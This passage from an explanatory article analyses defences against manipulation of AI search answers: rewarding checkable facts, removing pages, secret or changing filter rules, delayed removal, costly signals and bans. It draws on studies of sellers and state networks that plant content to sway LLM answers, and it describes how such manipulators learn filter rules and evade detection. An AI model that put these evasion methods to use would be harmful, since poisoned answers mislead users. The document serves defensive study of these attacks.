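| Defence (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, shopping questions) | Cut in the rewritten pages' visibility | Final visibility compared with before any rewriting |
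|---|---|---|
| Removing suspicious pages | 50% | 51% lower |
| Penalties and rewards | 14% | 2% higher |

Xu and colleagues conclude that rewards protect users without hurting publishers. But the two columns together imply that the rewriting had raised visibility by about 19% in the reward test and not at all in the removal test. The reward system could therefore lower visibility by reversing that gain, while removal could only push pages below their original level. In direct ratings of the finished answers, the two defences scored almost the same (0.520 and 0.515 out of 1).

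The reward system held up fairly well when Xu and colleagues told the simulated publisher how it worked. It performed worse than before but still better than warnings, because the publisher could easily exploit it by presenting more checkable facts.

However, "checkable" here means only that a fact was in the page's earlier version, so a fake test result that had been on a weedkiller page from the start could earn a reward. When the system checked claims against other websites, it missed many invented ones if the simulated publisher had created a page to support them. The method is therefore better suited to exaggeration on existing pages than to pages planted with false claims.

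### Secret and changing rules

Secrecy makes a filter harder to study, but the rule can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn it from its decisions. The students in Raifer's study improved their rankings without knowing the rule. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised the assumption that attackers know a filter perfectly, but showed that attackers can efficiently learn enough about a simple filter to get past it.

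Secrecy can also cause mistakes about honest people. If the bar is secretly at 52, a qualified person with a score of 50 may not know to add two points, and Jury will wrongly reject them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which publishing the rule is more accurate. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. Hiding the rule raised the worst-case limit on the decision-maker's mistakes.

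Even with these results, a platform could publish the standards that pages must meet and keep secret the signals it uses to detect fake accounts. An honest publisher doesn't need to know those signals to write a good page.

Changing the rules can make a manipulator's knowledge out of date. When Mordo and colleagues tested their best trained model on three unfamiliar ranking systems, it won only 27–29% of rounds instead of 60%. But a model trained on a different system won 44–58% of rounds on three systems it had never seen. Neither model could retrain after the change, but a real manipulator could. Frequent changes also hurt honest publishers, who may lose readers without changing anything themselves.

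### Slower feedback

A platform can also make it harder for manipulators to learn which posts it caught and why, for example by removing posts in large batches. But delaying removal gives the manipulator more time to earn money. If the platform detects the weedkiller seller's forum posts on day three and removes them on day ten, the seller makes a $300 profit instead of a $50 loss. The delay could be worthwhile only if manipulators' confusion keeps the filter effective against many later campaigns.

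Leaving the posts online but immediately excluding them from AI answers would avoid this drawback. The seller could still ask the system about weedkillers, but would need to ask many times to be sure the product had disappeared, because AI answers vary from one attempt to the next. An honest publisher whose page the filter had wrongly excluded would have the same difficulty, and might take weeks to realise there was something to appeal against.

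### Signals that are expensive to fake

Hardt and colleagues tested whether a filter works better when it accounts for which features spammers can change without losing customers. They used 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people recommend places. They treated the number of words as easy to change, because a spammer can write a longer message and keep the same customers. They treated links and phone numbers as hard to remove, because customers need them to reach the seller. A filter based on these rough estimates beat a standard one in simulations, even when spammers changed their posts only a little and the estimates were somewhat wrong.

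Links and phone numbers are less useful for detecting manipulation of AI answers, because a planted post can promote a product just by naming it. A platform can look at an account's age and followers instead, but manipulators can spread the cost of a trusted account across many clients. If the account costs $1,000 to build, a seller who uses it once may never earn that back, while a GEO company that uses it for 100 clients pays $10 per client. Scammers who upload a file to a university's website benefit from its reputation without building their own.

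Honest newcomers have no old accounts and no clients to share the cost. Signals that take money or effort to produce work best when honest work produces them anyway, as with a gardener's dated photographs of a season-long weedkiller test. Even those photographs are useful only as long as faking them takes more money or effort than taking real ones.

### Penalties that outlast one page

Removing a page costs the manipulator only what that page would have earned. Banning a whole account, site or company can cost much more:

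expected profit = profit from the campaign − chance of a ban × value of what the ban destroys

If the seller's campaign brings in a $300 profit but carries a 50% risk of losing a website worth $1,000, the seller should expect to lose $200. With a disposable website worth $50, the seller should still expect to make $275. Long-lasting penalties therefore deter established businesses more than people who use throwaway accounts, unless the platform can link those accounts.

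*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) also found that future losses matter. Hu models two sellers who repeatedly choose whether to manipulate an AI search engine. If one does, the other can retaliate by doing the same. The sellers are more likely to hold back when attacks are expensive and they care about future income.

Hu also found that making attacks less likely to succeed can sometimes encourage them. When attacks nearly always work, two sellers who both attack can ruin the results and drive customers away. A filter that lowers the success rate to a moderate level makes that outcome less likely, and in some versions of the model the weaker attacks also cost less. This finding is theoretical and assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked.

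Severe penalties do more harm when they are applied by mistake. An honest company may lose a few customers if a platform wrongly removes one of its pages, but it could go out of business if the platform bans its whole website. A rival could also try to trigger a ban by planting suspicious posts that praise the company. A platform therefore needs stronger evidence and a faster appeals process for banning a company than for removing a page.

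### Manipulators who don't need a profit

The same models can describe political manipulators, because the gain doesn't have to be money. Dalvi and colleagues define the gain as "utility" and mention counter-terrorism as a possible application. But a government that wants people to believe a claim doesn't need sales to cover its costs, so it may continue long after a seller would give up. It may also pay contractors to publish pages, whether or not any AI answer system uses them. The Pravda network, for example, kept running after EU sanctions.

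Filtering can still reduce how much such a group achieves. Suppose it has $10,000 and each campaign costs $200, so it can pay for 50. If filtering shortens each campaign from ten days to three, the group's total exposure falls from 500 campaign-days to 150. The group may spend its whole budget either way, so a platform should measure how many answers still repeat the false claims, not whether the group has stopped.

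Political manipulators may also need their content to stay up for much less time. The profit formula assumes that every day is worth the same, but a false story about a candidate could have most of its effect in the last three days before an election, so removing it on the fourth day would be too late.
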